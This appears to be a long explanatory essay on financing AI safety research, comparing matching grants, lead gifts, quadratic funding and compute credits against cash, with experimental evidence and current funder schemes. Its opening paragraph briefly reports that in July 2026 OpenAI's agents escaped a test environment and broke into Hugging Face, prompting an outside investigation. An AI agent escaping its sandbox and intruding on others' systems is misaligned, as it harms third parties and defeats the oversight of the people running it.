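Grants are more likely to replace a developer's own spending when they fund outsiders to do practical work that the developer would otherwise have to do or buy itself. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Redwood depends on philanthropy, including a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so donors probably paid for part of an investigation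 that OpenAI badly needed. Coefficient Giving has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

Donors may still have been right to pay. Investigators who depend on the company's fees have a reason to go easy on it, and Berger defended the arrangement to the news site Semafor by saying "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". The public gets an independent report, though the company also saves some money. When research doesn't need to be independent, a funder replaces less of developers' own spending if it chooses questions they neglect, such as how to prevent rare catastrophes.

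## Do matching grants bring in money that would not have come anyway?

Other donors can respond to a lump-sum grant by giving less, but a matching grant is paid only if somebody else pays too. A funder might double what a company or university spends on alignment research from its own budget, which changes how the recipient divides its money. Or a philanthropist might double what the public gives to a non-profit, which changes what donors do. Nearly all the experiments are about donors.

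The limited evidence on matching a recipient's own spending comes largely from American federal grants, and it is discouraging. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Matching Requirements* (2006), the 87 largest programmes made up 95 percent of federal grant spending in 1995. Of these, 46 required no match and only three required the recipient to pay half or more. Recipients could often count contributions in kind, such as office space, equipment or volunteers' time, and many officials told federal auditors that they thought of such matches as free. A university could meet a similar condition on an alignment grant by counting a professor's existing salary and a share of the building's costs. Requiring new cash made officials take more interest in how a programme was run, but it also deterred the governments most short of money.

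### Why a match should raise more than a gift

In the earlier example, philanthropists A and B each gave $20 million, though both would have been happier if each had given $30 million.

Now suppose each promises to add a dollar for every dollar the other gives. When A gives a dollar, research receives two, so A wants to give more, and so does B. Each ends up giving $15 million directly and another $15 million to match the other's gift, for a total of $60 million. The economist Joel Guttman showed in 1978 that donors who announce match rates before deciding what to give can overcome free-riding in this way, without anyone forcing them to contribute.

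An outside funder can use the same method. If a new funder adds 25 cents to every dollar from A and B, A and B keep giving $20 million each, the new funder pays $10 million, and research receives $50 million. A plain gift of $10 million raised the total only to $43.3 million. The match adds three times as much because A and B would lose some of the matching money if they gave less.

James Andreoni and Ted Bergstrom argued in 1996 that a match can raise total funding even if the donors pay for it through their taxes. Suppose the government matches A and B dollar for dollar and taxes each of them for half the bill. Giving an extra dollar then costs A $1.50, including the extra tax, but research receives $2. Each gives $12 million and pays $12 million in tax, and the total rises from $40 million to $48 million. A lump-sum grant funded by taxing the same two people left the total at $40 million.

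All this assumes that donors believe the promise and care about what the charity receives. A donor who cares only about the size of their own gift has no reason to change it in response to a match.

### What donors did in the experiments

The largest early test used a fundraising letter that an American civil-liberties charity sent to 50,083 previous donors in August 2005. Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, randomly chose two-thirds of them to be told that a fellow member would match each dollar they gave with one, two or three dollars. The rest got the same letter without the offer. The match raised the share of people who gave from 1.8 to 2.2 percent, and increased donors' own gifts by 19 percent, from 81 to 97 cents per letter sent. The average gift among those who gave hardly changed.

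A higher match rate did not raise more money, even though fundraising manuals had long advised charities to seek the highest rate they could get. Donors gave 94 cents per letter at 1:1, $1.03 at 2:1 and 94 cents at 3:1, and chance could easily explain the differences. The limit on the match also made no clear difference, whether letters gave a figure from $25,000 to $100,000 or didn't mention one.

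A higher match rate cost the matching donor more but brought in about the same amount of new money. At 1:1, the matching donor paid 94 cents per letter and raised 12 cents more than the plain letter would have, which is 13 cents of new money per matching dollar. At 3:1, the matching donor paid $2.81 per letter and raised about the same 12 cents, which is about 4 cents per matching dollar.

Even the 19 percent gain is less certain than the size of the mailing suggests, because so few people replied. It amounts to 15 cents per letter, about twice its standard error. Giving rose 55 percent in states that had voted for George W. Bush and did not change in the others. *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011), a follow-up with nearly 20,000 earlier donors, found only weak evidence that matching helped.

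A letter offering a match, unlike the plain letter, also tells people that a rich donor thinks well of the charity. Donors may have been responding to that news and not to the price. *Matched Fundraising* (Huck and Rasul, 2010) separates the two effects. In June 2006 the Bavarian State Opera sent about 14,000 customers one of four letters asking them to support a music project for disadvantaged children. The first mentioned no other donor. The second said that a generous donor had already given €60,000. The other two said that the donor would add either 50 cents or one euro to each euro given, up to €60,000 of the donor's money.

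| Appeal | Donors' own gifts | Gifts plus match |
|---|---|---|
| Karlan and List, per letter sent: no match | $0.81 | $0.81 |
| 1:1 match | $0.94 | $1.87 |
| 2:1 match | $1.03 | $3.08 |
| 3:1 match | $0.94 | $3.75 |
| Huck and Rasul, per person who gave: no lead donor | €74 | €74 |
| Lead gift announced | €132 | €132 |
| 50 percent match | €101 | €151 |
| 100 percent match | €92 | €185 |

The average donation nearly doubled when the opera announced a lead gift. Using the gift to match donations instead lowered the average, and the more generous match lowered it further. Slightly more people gave when there was a match (4.2 percent, up from 3.5), but not enough to make up for the smaller donations. For every 1,000 letters, donors gave about €4,600 when the opera only announced the gift, €4,200 with the 50 percent match and €3,900 with the full match.

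The best letter therefore depends on whether the lead donor would give the €60,000 without a match. If so, the opera should announce the gift and not offer a match. If the donor will give only as a match, the opera should accept, because even €92 is more than the €74 that the plain letter brought in, and the opera also receives the matching money.

*Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity* (Rondeau and List, 2008) found a similar order in a much smaller trial with the Sierra Club in British Columbia. Each of four letters went to 750 supporters. An appeal for $5,000 raised $1,375 with no lead donor, $1,620 when the club announced it already had $2,500, and $1,235 when the $2,500 was offered as a match. None of the appeals reached its target. Only 137 people gave in the whole trial, so the difference between the announced gift and the match could easily be due to chance.

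They also ran a laboratory version in which students knew exactly what the shared project was worth to them. The announced gift did not raise contributions, and the match reduced them. This fits the idea that a lead gift works mainly because people take it as a sign that a project is good, since the students had nothing to learn from it.

An alignment group's donors are more like the opera's customers than like the students. Few of them can judge a paper on interpretability, so a large gift from somebody who can gives them useful information. Karlan and List (2013), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, found that a match raised more money for a development charity when the letter named the Gates Foundation as its source. Naming the foundation had a larger effect on people who had given to other poverty charities, who were probably more likely to know it.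 By the same logic, a named grantmaker with a record in alignment should draw more gifts than an anonymous one.

Some donors respond to matches differently from the Munich opera-goers. Huck's *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match* describes a later experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan in which a match raised giving by 37 percent. He attributes this to poorer donors being more sensitive to price. He also recommends matching only gifts above a threshold, ideally set just above each donor's last gift, so that regular donors don't receive a match for their usual amount. A subsidy for a company's spending above a baseline works the same way. Alignment's individual donors include many well-paid software engineers, who presumably respond more like the opera-goers.

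### How much of the increase comes from donors?

Reviews of this literature can seem to contradict the Munich result. *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) combined 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers, and its July 2026 revision put the average elasticity under matching at 2.44. That looks well above 1, the point at which a subsidy starts to bring in more than it costs, but the paper uses a different measure of elasticity.

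Their elasticity is the percentage rise in what the charity receives, including matching money, divided by the percentage fall from the starting price. A 1:1 match halves the price, so if donors give the same amount as before, receipts double and the elasticity is 2 (100 percent divided by 50 percent). At an elasticity of 2.44, receipts rise by 122 percent and donors' own gifts by about 11 percent. Estimates based directly on what donors paid imply a rise nearer 18 percent. Both figures are in line with the 15 percent in Karlan and List's 1:1 group.

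The true figure may be lower, because Clochard and colleagues found signs of publication bias. Correcting for it cut the average elasticity for matches and tax rebates together from about 1.75 to 1.12. They did not report a separate correction for matches, but a proportional one would turn the 11 percent rise in donors' own gifts into an 11 percent fall. Just over half of the studies also gave participants the money they then donated, which differs greatly from asking people to give their own.

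They also found that people respond much more to a match than to a rebate that costs them the same. This is probably because donors pick a round sum and do not adjust it much for either offer, so a match adds to what the charity receives, while a rebate goes back to the donor. A government that wants to encourage gifts to alignment groups would therefore probably do better by matching them than by giving donors a tax deduction of equal value.

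*Matching Schemes and Public Goods* (Epperson and Reif, 2017) concludes that a match usually raises the total without reducing what individuals give, which fits most of this evidence. That is a good result if the matching money is new, but if the charity would have received it anyway, the only gain is any increase in donors' own gifts, and the change in those is small and sometimes negative.

Matching may also affect what people give after the campaign ends. Rondeau and List report that in Stephan Meier's experiment with students in Zurich, a match raised gifts at first, but the same people later gave less, for a net loss. In the Gates experiment, the gains lasted beyond the matching period. One possible explanation, which two experiments can't settle, is that students who had given only because of the match saw no reason to continue without it, while donors in the Gates experiment had learned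 something lasting about the charity.

### Matches that change nothing

Matching grants often don't double donors' gifts, although charities like to say they do. A philanthropist who has already decided to give a group $500,000 can call the money a match, then give the full amount even if the group's supporters give only $300,000. The supporters' gifts then have no effect on how much the philanthropist gives. Critics call this an illusory match.

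Most cases lie between the real and the illusory. Let m be the match rate and q the share of the matching money that the funder would have given to the group regardless. Then a donor's dollar raises the group's income by

1 + m(1 − q)

With a 1:1 match and q at 0.8, a donor's dollar brings the group $1.20 instead of the advertised $2. The extra 20 cents may add little to the field as a whole, depending on where the funder would otherwise have spent it. If it would have gone to another alignment group that does 90 percent as much good per dollar, moving it gains only 2 cents' worth of good, and the donor's dollar does $1.02 of good in total.

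Caps create a further problem that donors tend to overlook. If a match will reach its limit anyway, an early gift only uses up matching money that a later gift would have drawn. In 2023, Coefficient Giving promised up to $3.5 million in matching money to each of two grantmaking funds. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports a lot of AI safety work, had claimed all of it by 21 December. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement, had reached $1.3 million and did not expect to hit the limit by the January deadline. The match was therefore more valuable to donors at the Infrastructure Fund, because each extra dollar there brought in money that might otherwise have stayed with Coefficient Giving.

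A funder can answer the charge that its match is illusory by making a binding commitment to keep any money that other donors don't match. This makes the match real, but if other donors don't give enough, the funder has to leave a group it thinks is good short of money, so it will be strongly tempted to relent. A foundation that runs matches every year has more reason to hold firm than a one-time funder, because donors who remember it relenting would be less likely to believe its next match.

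A funder that is unsure about a group can also use a match to learn whether other people, some of whom know the staff or use the research, will put in their own money. The size of its grant then depends on their judgement, and the lower price of giving is a side effect. This requires the match to be conditional, but it can work even if the donors would have given anyway.

Several American states, including Kentucky and North Carolina, have added state money when a local firm won a grant from the federal Small Business Innovation Research programme. The state pays after federal reviewers have decided, so its money cannot have changed their decision. In effect, the state gives a lump sum to firms that a competent reviewer has picked, and saves the cost of running its own competition. It can attract more federal money only indirectly, by encouraging more firms to apply or by helping a winner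 do well enough to earn the programme's larger second award. An alignment funder could similarly top up every grant from UK AISI, which would save the cost of selecting projects but do little to make UK AISI spend more.

A funder that would have given the money anyway can simply give it and announce the gift. In Munich, this raised more than a genuine match did, without misleading donors. Karlan and List point out that people who see a match as a marketing trick may ignore it or think less of the charity. That seems a particular risk in AI safety, where many donors come from a movement that prides itself on asking what a gift changes.

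### Pledges and funding shares in AI safety

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses matching grants more regularly than any other funder in AI safety. It may split an award into an outright grant and a matching pledge. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Flourishing Future Foundation (FFF)* lists a 2025 award of $300,000, made up of a $30,000 outright grant and a $270,000 matching pledge. Nine-tenths of the award therefore depended on other donors, so the total of the fund's published awards overstates what it paid if some recipients raised too little to receive their full match.

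The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, had a larger pledge for its 2025 fundraiser. The fund would match the first $1.6 million dollar for dollar, and any unclaimed money would return to Tallinn. Partway through the campaign, MIRI did not look close to $1.6 million, so a gift then had a good chance of triggering the match. But someone who worked part-time for the fund guessed that it would have given MIRI less without the match, though not a lot less, which would make q fairly high. This is one person's guess about one award, and the fund has wanted to favour applicants who ask for matching money, which should make later pledges more conditional in practice.

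Tallinn's budget is also flexible. He can give more in a year with good applications and less in a year with poor ones, so money that MIRI fails to claim need not go to another group that year. Triggering a match is therefore worth more to the field as a whole if the money would otherwise have gone unspent for a long time. It makes little difference if he would have given the money to a similar group the following spring.

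Some matching pledges have a minimum as well as a maximum. Modeling Cooperation, which builds software for studying competition between AI developers, could get up to $26,000 from the fund at 1:1, but only if it raised at least $10,000. If it had raised $9,000, the next $1,000 would bring in $10,000 from the fund, a match rate of 10:1 for that donor. The first donor can't tell whether their gift will be matched. A minimum makes sense if the funder wants proof of outside support, or if the project can't start on half the money. But when the sums are this small, a single friend of the group could secure the match by giving the last $1,000.

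Coefficient Giving mostly matches without saying so. In Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it explains that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. Suppose a group will take no more than half its income from Coefficient Giving, and Coefficient Giving would like to give more than that. Each dollar from somebody else then allows it to add another dollar. With a general limit of s on its share, each outside dollar unlocks

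s / (1 − s)

which is 67 cents if the limit is 40 percent and $1.50 if it is 60 percent. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal 1:1 matches to push grantees to find other donors.

Say a group needs $10 million and other donors give it $3 million. If Coefficient Giving limits itself to 50 percent of the group's funding, it adds $3 million and the group has $6 million. An extra $1 million from an outside donor lets Coefficient Giving add another $1 million, which brings the total to $8 million. Without the limit, if Coefficient Giving filled whatever gap remained, the group would already have its $10 million, and the extra $1 million would only save Coefficient Giving $1 million. The outside donor does get an implicit match, but only because the limit had held back money that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have given.

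Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on the group's work. Coefficient Giving argues for it mainly for policy groups, which lose influence if they seem to speak for one billionaire. A conservative think tank, for example, benefits from having conservative donors. Funding doesn't affect whether a theorem about deceptive models is true, but a research group with one funder can still lose all its funding when that funder's interests change. For alignment groups, the limit is therefore mostly a form of insurance, and it means doing less research now.

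A donor who wants to increase the total amount of research therefore needs to know whether a group's big funder covers whatever is missing from the budget or pays a fixed share of it. The group's director can usually tell them.

### Who attracts a match?

Matching grants go to groups that can raise money. A well-known non-profit with a mailing list can claim a $500,000 pledge in a month, while two mathematicians with a promising idea and no supporters can't claim any of it, even though they may be the ones it would help most. Researchers also have to spend time on appeals to get the match. But a match discourages recipients from cutting back on fundraising once a grant arrives, which Andreoni and Payne found American charities tend to do.

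Popularity is a fair guide to quality when many donors know the work first-hand, but for much of alignment research, few do. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi (2025), a three-time recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, thinks that the opportunities most people can easily assess are probably getting funded already. He urges donors to use local knowledge to support work that is hard to explain. He particularly values agent foundations, a mathematical field that studies what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. A match would do little for this field because it has few practitioners, produces no demonstrations and fits few big donors' plans. He would also rather give some people unconditional support than make them keep justifying their work.

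He advises the fund on which groups to support and also publishes a list of where he thinks other donors should give. If readers follow the list and the fund then treats their matched gifts as independent evidence of a group's quality, the fund is partly counting his opinion twice. A similar problem arises when small donors copy Coefficient Giving. A funder learns most from gifts by people who had their own reasons for giving, such as researchers at other laboratories who have used the group's tools.

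A matching grant suits an established group with plausible donors it has never properly asked. Pooling several funders' money, as the Alignment Project does, avoids matching's bias towards groups with a following, because reviewers choose the projects and applicants need no donors of their own.

### Rewarding the number of donors

An ordinary match treats one gift of $100 and a hundred gifts of $1 alike. Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018, favours the hundred. If the donors to a project give c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

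(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

and a sponsor pays the difference between this and what the donors gave. A single gift of $100 gets no match. Four gifts of $25 produce $400, and a hundred gifts of $1 produce $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900.

The formula uses squares and roots to counter free-riding. If S is the sum of the square roots of all the donations and donor i has given cᵢ, another dollar from that donor raises the project's income by S/√cᵢ dollars, so a small donor among many gets a very high match rate. Each donor keeps giving until another dollar of project income is worth √cᵢ/S dollars to them. Across all donors, these values add up to exactly one dollar, which is the condition for the best level of spending. Pigou's approach leads to the same level, but the formula doesn't require anyone to estimate the external benefit.

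Quadratic funding relies on donors acting separately. One person who splits $100 among a hundred false accounts collects $9,900 from the sponsor. Organisers can check identities, but they cannot easily stop real people from agreeing to support one another's projects, or an employer from suggesting that its staff each give a dollar. Alignment researchers and their donors form a small community where many people know each other, so some would coordinate without intending to cheat. The sponsor's bill is also hard to predict. If a hundred researchers each gave $20 to a piece of free software for testing models, the formula would award it $200,000 on gifts of $2,000, so in practice a sponsor sets a fixed pool and scales every award down. Scaling weakens the theoretical result, but the method could still be useful for dividing a modest sum among shared tools, which have many users who know what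 the tools are worth to them.

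## When are compute credits better than cash?

Recipients of subsidies, grants and matches decide how much of the money to spend on people and how much on computers. Compute credits take that decision away. Governments face a similar choice between giving poor households money and giving them food, housing and medical care. Most of the theory about credits comes from research on those programmes.

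*Transfers in Cash and In-Kind* (Currie and Gahvari, 2008) explains the standard result that a recipient is at least as well off with cash as with goods of the same price. A household given $300 in cash instead of $300 in food vouchers could buy the same food, or buy less food and something it wanted more. If the household could resell the vouchers at full price, they would be as good as cash. Goods are worth even less when the recipient can't add to them. A household can top up its vouchers with its own money, but a tenant with a free flat has to give it up to move to a bigger one.

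A group that runs out of cloud credits can buy more computing time from the same provider. A group with a fixed allocation on a government supercomputer may not have that option. If a training run needs twice the allocation and the machine's time is not for sale, the group may have to move the whole run elsewhere.

The result concerns only what the recipient prefers. Credits can still be the better choice if they cost the provider much less than their price, if they include something that nobody sells, or if the funder cares how the recipient spends the money.

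### What is $100,000 of credits worth?

Suppose a cloud company gives an alignment group $100,000 of credits, and the group would have bought $30,000 of computing anyway. That part of the gift is as good as cash, because it frees $30,000 of the group's own money. The other $70,000 buys computing that the group would not have paid for itself. Say the first dollar of these extra credits is worth a full dollar to the group, and the value of each further dollar falls by one cent for every $1,000 spent. The last dollar is then worth 30 cents and the average is 65 cents, so the extra credits are worth $45,500. The group would be just as happy with a cheque for $75,500 as with the whole gift.

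The credits may cost the company less than the cheque. If its chips would otherwise sit idle, the company pays for little more than electricity, but if chips are scarce, it gives up hours it could have sold. The table uses an assumed running cost of 15 percent of the price.

| Use of the chips without the gift | Cost of the credits to the company | Value to the group per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
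| All idle | $15,000 | $5.03 |
| Half idle, half sold | $57,500 | $1.31 |
| All sold | $100,000 | $0.76 |

A dollar of cash is worth a dollar to the group, so credits are the cheaper way to help if the company could have sold less than about 71 percent of the donated computing time.

Computing power was scarce in 2026. Nvidia's finance chief had said in November 2025 that "the clouds are sold out", according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. An analyst quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026) said that leading AI companies were running out of capacity, and OpenAI had cut back its video tool to free computing power for other services. Rents rose 35 percent from January for Nvidia's H100 chip and 160 percent for the newer H200, according to a venture capital firm's figures in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even six-year-old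 chips cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

A cloud company that gave away computing in these conditions probably gave up sales, so the bottom row of the table is the most realistic. Credits for an API, which lets software send requests to a model, may be cheaper to give, because API prices help the developer recover the cost of training the model, and an extra user doesn't add to that cost. But if the developer is short of chips, free users still take capacity from paying ones.

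The advertised value of credits can also exceed what the same computing would cost. In mid-October 2026, customers paid an average of about $2.74 an hour for an H100 according to one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). If a provider valued its credits at the advertised price, a $100,000 gift would cover computing that a group could rent for about $78,000. The two measures cover different providers, so the gap is only a rough guide.

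When prices rise, a grant of a fixed number of compute hours keeps its value better than cash. The International Growth Centre's *In-kind transfers as insurance* describes research on rice in India, where a 10 percent rise in the market price made households 1.1 percentage points more likely to fall below a minimum level of calories. A ration of rice protects a household from the rise, while a fixed sum of money buys less. Similarly, a $100,000 grant made in January 2026 would have paid for about a quarter fewer H100 hours once rents had risen by 35 percent. Credits measured in dollars protect against rising prices only if the provider also holds its prices.

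### What do the current schemes offer?

The best-known American scheme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers time on government supercomputers and credits donated by companies. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in 2024 and says it has supported over 800 research projects, with more than 25 private partners. Applicants write a proposal of up to three pages. They must work at an eligible American organisation, use the computing within 12 months and make their results public (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*). A decision can take three months, though a group can get a small trial allocation in about two weeks.

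Safety research has to compete with other subjects. In the original NAIRR call, research on AI safety, reliability, security and privacy was one priority alongside others such as cancer treatment, farming and manufacturing (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, *NAIRR Program*).

Company schemes are smaller but often more specific. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning (further training) existing models. In August 2026 it offered credits for safety research on open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download (Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026)). Each grant is worth up to $50,000, and recipients may use it only for the project they proposed (Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic also offer API credits (OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program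 FAQ*; Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026)).

| Scheme | Amount | Must use within | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | Depends on the project | 12 months | American organisation, public results |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 | 12 months | Approved project only, company must approve some publications |
| OpenAI | Up to $1,000 | 12 months | Research organisation or non-profit, public models only |
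| Anthropic | Usually $1,000 | – | Safety and alignment topics, standard models only |

An established group would usually have spent more than $1,000 on the same API anyway, so a credit of that size may not lead to any extra experiments. But a student with no research budget might be unable to start without it. OpenAI says it especially wants to support researchers with few resources, and they are the group for whom a small credit is most likely to lead to new work.

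Both companies have offered more for other purposes. In 2025 Anthropic's programme for using AI in science offered up to $20,000 of credits, according to the University of British Columbia's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Fellowship* (2026) announced a programme for outside safety researchers that runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and gives fellows a monthly stipend and mentoring. These amounts do not show how much either company spends on safety compared with other subjects, because the number of awards is not known.

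A philanthropic funder has less reason to give credits, because it has no idle chips and must buy computing at the market price. In 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for a programme of about $40 million that included quick grants for API credits (*A Call for AI Safety Research*). It was paying cash for credits that the researcher had chosen to buy. The Alignment Project offers some grantees cloud credits as well as money.

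### Access that money cannot buy

Some alignment research needs a kind of model access that ordinary users cannot buy. Checking whether a model asserts statements that it represents as false requires looking at its internal activity, which an ordinary API does not reveal. Finding dangerous behaviour before a model is released requires early access to it. A cash grant is no substitute for such access if the developer will not sell it, so the usual argument for cash does not apply.

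The large companies' standard credit schemes give most applicants only a discount on access they could already buy. OpenAI's credits work only with publicly available models. Anthropic's credits exclude non-public models, which the company reserves for a very small number of partners who test models before release. OpenAI's safety fellows get credits but no access to internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*.

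Anthropic also controls some access separately from its free credits. Researchers can request access to certain retired models, but they pay the normal price. Those who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption from the usage policy, which sets out what users may do with the models. A researcher without such a contact may have the money for an experiment but lack permission to run it.

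Open-weight models are often a good substitute in research on a model's internals. Anyone with enough computing power can run them, examine their activity and change them, so either cash or cloud credits will do. Tinker credits are useful for studying how further training changes a model's behaviour. For example, Thinking Machines Lab suggests studying why training on a narrow harmful task can make a model behave badly in unrelated ones. Such work can't show whether a particular closed model has the same problem, but it can produce a test that its developer could run.

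Developers could therefore help most by giving researchers access that they do not sell. This need not use much computing. The main drawbacks for developers are probably the staff time it takes and the risk that secrets leak, which may explain why companies give $1,000 of ordinary credits more readily.

### Can credits attract the right applicants?

A funder may not know which applicants will do useful research, and cash attracts everyone. Currie and Gahvari describe an alternative called self-targeting, in which a government offers something that only the intended recipients are likely to want, or attaches a condition that burdens everyone else more. A long application, for example, may deter people with little need of the benefit, but it makes targeting worse if it deters those in need even more.

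NAIRR's requirement to publish results works in a similar way. Academics want to publish anyway, while a start-up would have to reveal its secrets. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) reports that EuroHPC, Europe's public supercomputing programme, also lets companies use its machines if they commit to publishing. Requiring publication does more to select public-spirited research than giving credits instead of cash, and a cash grant could have the same requirement.

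Offering API credits does little on its own to filter applicants, because almost anyone who writes software can use them. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, so its staff have to screen them. Some eligibility rules exclude people a funder would want. According to Argonne's description of NAIRR, reviewers will not consider applications from personal email addresses. This is a simple check against fraud, but it makes it harder for independent researchers to apply.

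Credits also let a funder rule out some other uses of the gift. The usual argument for food aid is that taxpayers care more about what poor people eat than about what else they buy. Currie and Gahvari give an example in which a poor household has $100 and receives help worth $125. If the help is cash, the household spends half of its $225, or $112.50, on the good that taxpayers care about. If the help is $125 of that good, the household consumes all of it, $12.50 more than with cash, and spends its own $100 on other things.

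An alignment funder usually cares about research rather than computing. If a non-profit that does only alignment research wants to spend $70,000 on a researcher instead of chips, the funder has no obvious reason to prevent it. Credits are more useful for funding a university department, which might spend cash on its many other interests, but only if the department would not have bought the computing anyway.

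### Does more computing lead to more academic research?

Nagar and Eaves estimate that NAIRR provides computing power equal to about 5,000 H100s, and argue that this is too little for American researchers. Renting that many H100s for a year would cost about $120 million at $2.74 an hour each. xAI has been expanding to 555,000 chips, according to the Broadband Breakfast article. Academics can't train models on that scale, but the gap doesn't show how much useful research they are failing to do.

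A shortage of free computing is also weak evidence that researchers need more of it. The group in the earlier example would accept another $20,000 of free computing even though it valued it at only 20 cents on the dollar. How groups spend unrestricted money is better evidence. If they mostly hire people, a lack of computing is probably not what holds them back.

According to FedScoop, Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, expects academics to be priced out of the largest systems but thinks they can still contribute if they can use systems one level down, because "you have to be in shooting distance" to show that an idea could work on a larger scale. That seems right for much alignment research. Researchers can first test a new way of detecting deception on a small model, but if it has worked only on a small model, a developer has little reason to trust it on its largest model.

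NSF says the pilot enabled work that "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible to pursue". It runs the programme, so it has an interest in describing it favourably. The 800 projects show that researchers wanted the computing, but without it some of them might have rented chips, used a university cluster or designed a smaller experiment.

Comparing successful applicants with unsuccessful ones would not settle the question, because reviewers look for experienced teams with feasible plans that are ready to start, and those teams tend to publish more anyway. Suppose successful applicants published five papers a year before the award and six after it, while unsuccessful applicants published four throughout. The computing can probably explain only one of the two extra papers. If unsuccessful applicants found computing elsewhere, the comparison would instead tend to understate the benefit,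 as happens with medical research grants.

NAIRR's procedures could provide better evidence. After reviewers approve a project, a committee matches it to a machine and may reduce its computing time because availability is limited. Some projects will therefore receive less computing time than equally good ones. A study could compare what these projects produce over the next few years.

Changes in the list of donors might provide another test of whether donated computing helps research. Texas Tech University's slides *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) list the Amazon, Google and Nvidia clouds as "on pause" in September 2025, and Dahan and colleagues still listed them that way in January 2026. If research slowed more in groups that had depended on these clouds than in similar groups that used government machines, the donated computing had probably made a difference. Neither set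 of slides explains the pause. The cause may be the general shortage of chips, or the companies may have given out all they had promised.

The number of papers would be a poor measure of success in alignment research, because more computing could help a group finish one convincing experiment instead of publishing four small ones. A better study would have independent researchers judge the results without knowing which groups received the extra computing.

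### Who pays the researchers?

Credits can't be used to pay salaries, and experiments need people to run them. Suppose a group with one researcher receives $100,000 of credits that expire after a year. If each experiment takes a month of the researcher's time and $5,000 of computing, the researcher can use at most $60,000 of the credits. The other $40,000 will expire unless the group can find money to hire someone else.

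Expiry dates make this worse for groups whose plans change. OpenAI's credits expire after 12 months, and researchers can't extend them or take them to a new university. A provider needs some limit because it can't keep chips available indefinitely for a project that may never start. But it could reduce the waste by releasing credits in stages, each expiring a year after the researcher asks for it.

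Thinking Machines Lab's safety grants offer only compute credits. Its grants for research on more interactive AI offered $100,000 in cash and $25,000 in Tinker credits, according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants. A safety group with no money for staff might prefer half as much in cash.

University overhead, the charge a university adds to a grant for buildings and administration, can make credits more attractive. If the charge is 50 percent of research costs, a $100,000 cheque leaves about $66,700 for research, less than the $75,500 the credits were worth to the group in the earlier example. A 2024 version of NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says overhead rates do not apply to its cloud providers. Overhead does help pay for the building the laboratory needs, but a researcher may see little benefit from paying more of it.

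This advantage disappears if the university charges overhead on the credits too. Thinking Machines Lab will not pay the overhead, so the researcher would have to get a waiver, find the money elsewhere or decline the grant.

Funders can let recipients choose. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lets applicants request any combination of money, computing and office space in San Francisco or Berlin. Grants are typically worth $30,000 to $100,000. However, the program strongly prefers people who will work in person at one of its sites, and it considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases.

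A cloud company could let a group choose between credits and the amount of cash those credits would cost the company. In the earlier example, a company with idle chips would offer $100,000 of credits or $15,000 in cash, and the group would choose the credits. If the company could have sold all the computing, it would offer $100,000 in either form, and the group would take the cash. The company would not need to know how much the group valued computing. Offering this choice works best with groups that do only alignment research, since a group with other interests might take the cash to spend on them.

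### Can researchers criticise the company that supports them?

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) points out that outside safety research is becoming more closely tied to leading developers. Several of these companies now pay outside researchers, mentor them and supply their computing. A researcher who hopes for another award may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the company. This can happen with cash too, but a company can also cut off unused credits, whereas it can't easily take back money the researcher has already spent.

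The rules on prohibited uses create a particular problem for safety research, because researchers have to ask a model to help with a dangerous task to find out whether it will. Anthropic does not exempt recipients of its credits from its usage policy, and it takes action when an organisation's requests break the rules too often. OpenAI also applies its normal policies and tells researchers whose accounts it has suspended in error to appeal. As an alternative, Anthropic pays people who find weaknesses in its safeguards. This arrangement suits someone looking for a single flaw better than someone who wants to measure how often several models fail.

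But researchers who buy access have to follow the same policies, so cash would not remove their dependence on the company. They depend on it because it controls the model, and credits only add a reason to keep it happy. Legal protection for good-faith safety testing, or an independent body to hear appeals, would help paying researchers as much as those with free credits.

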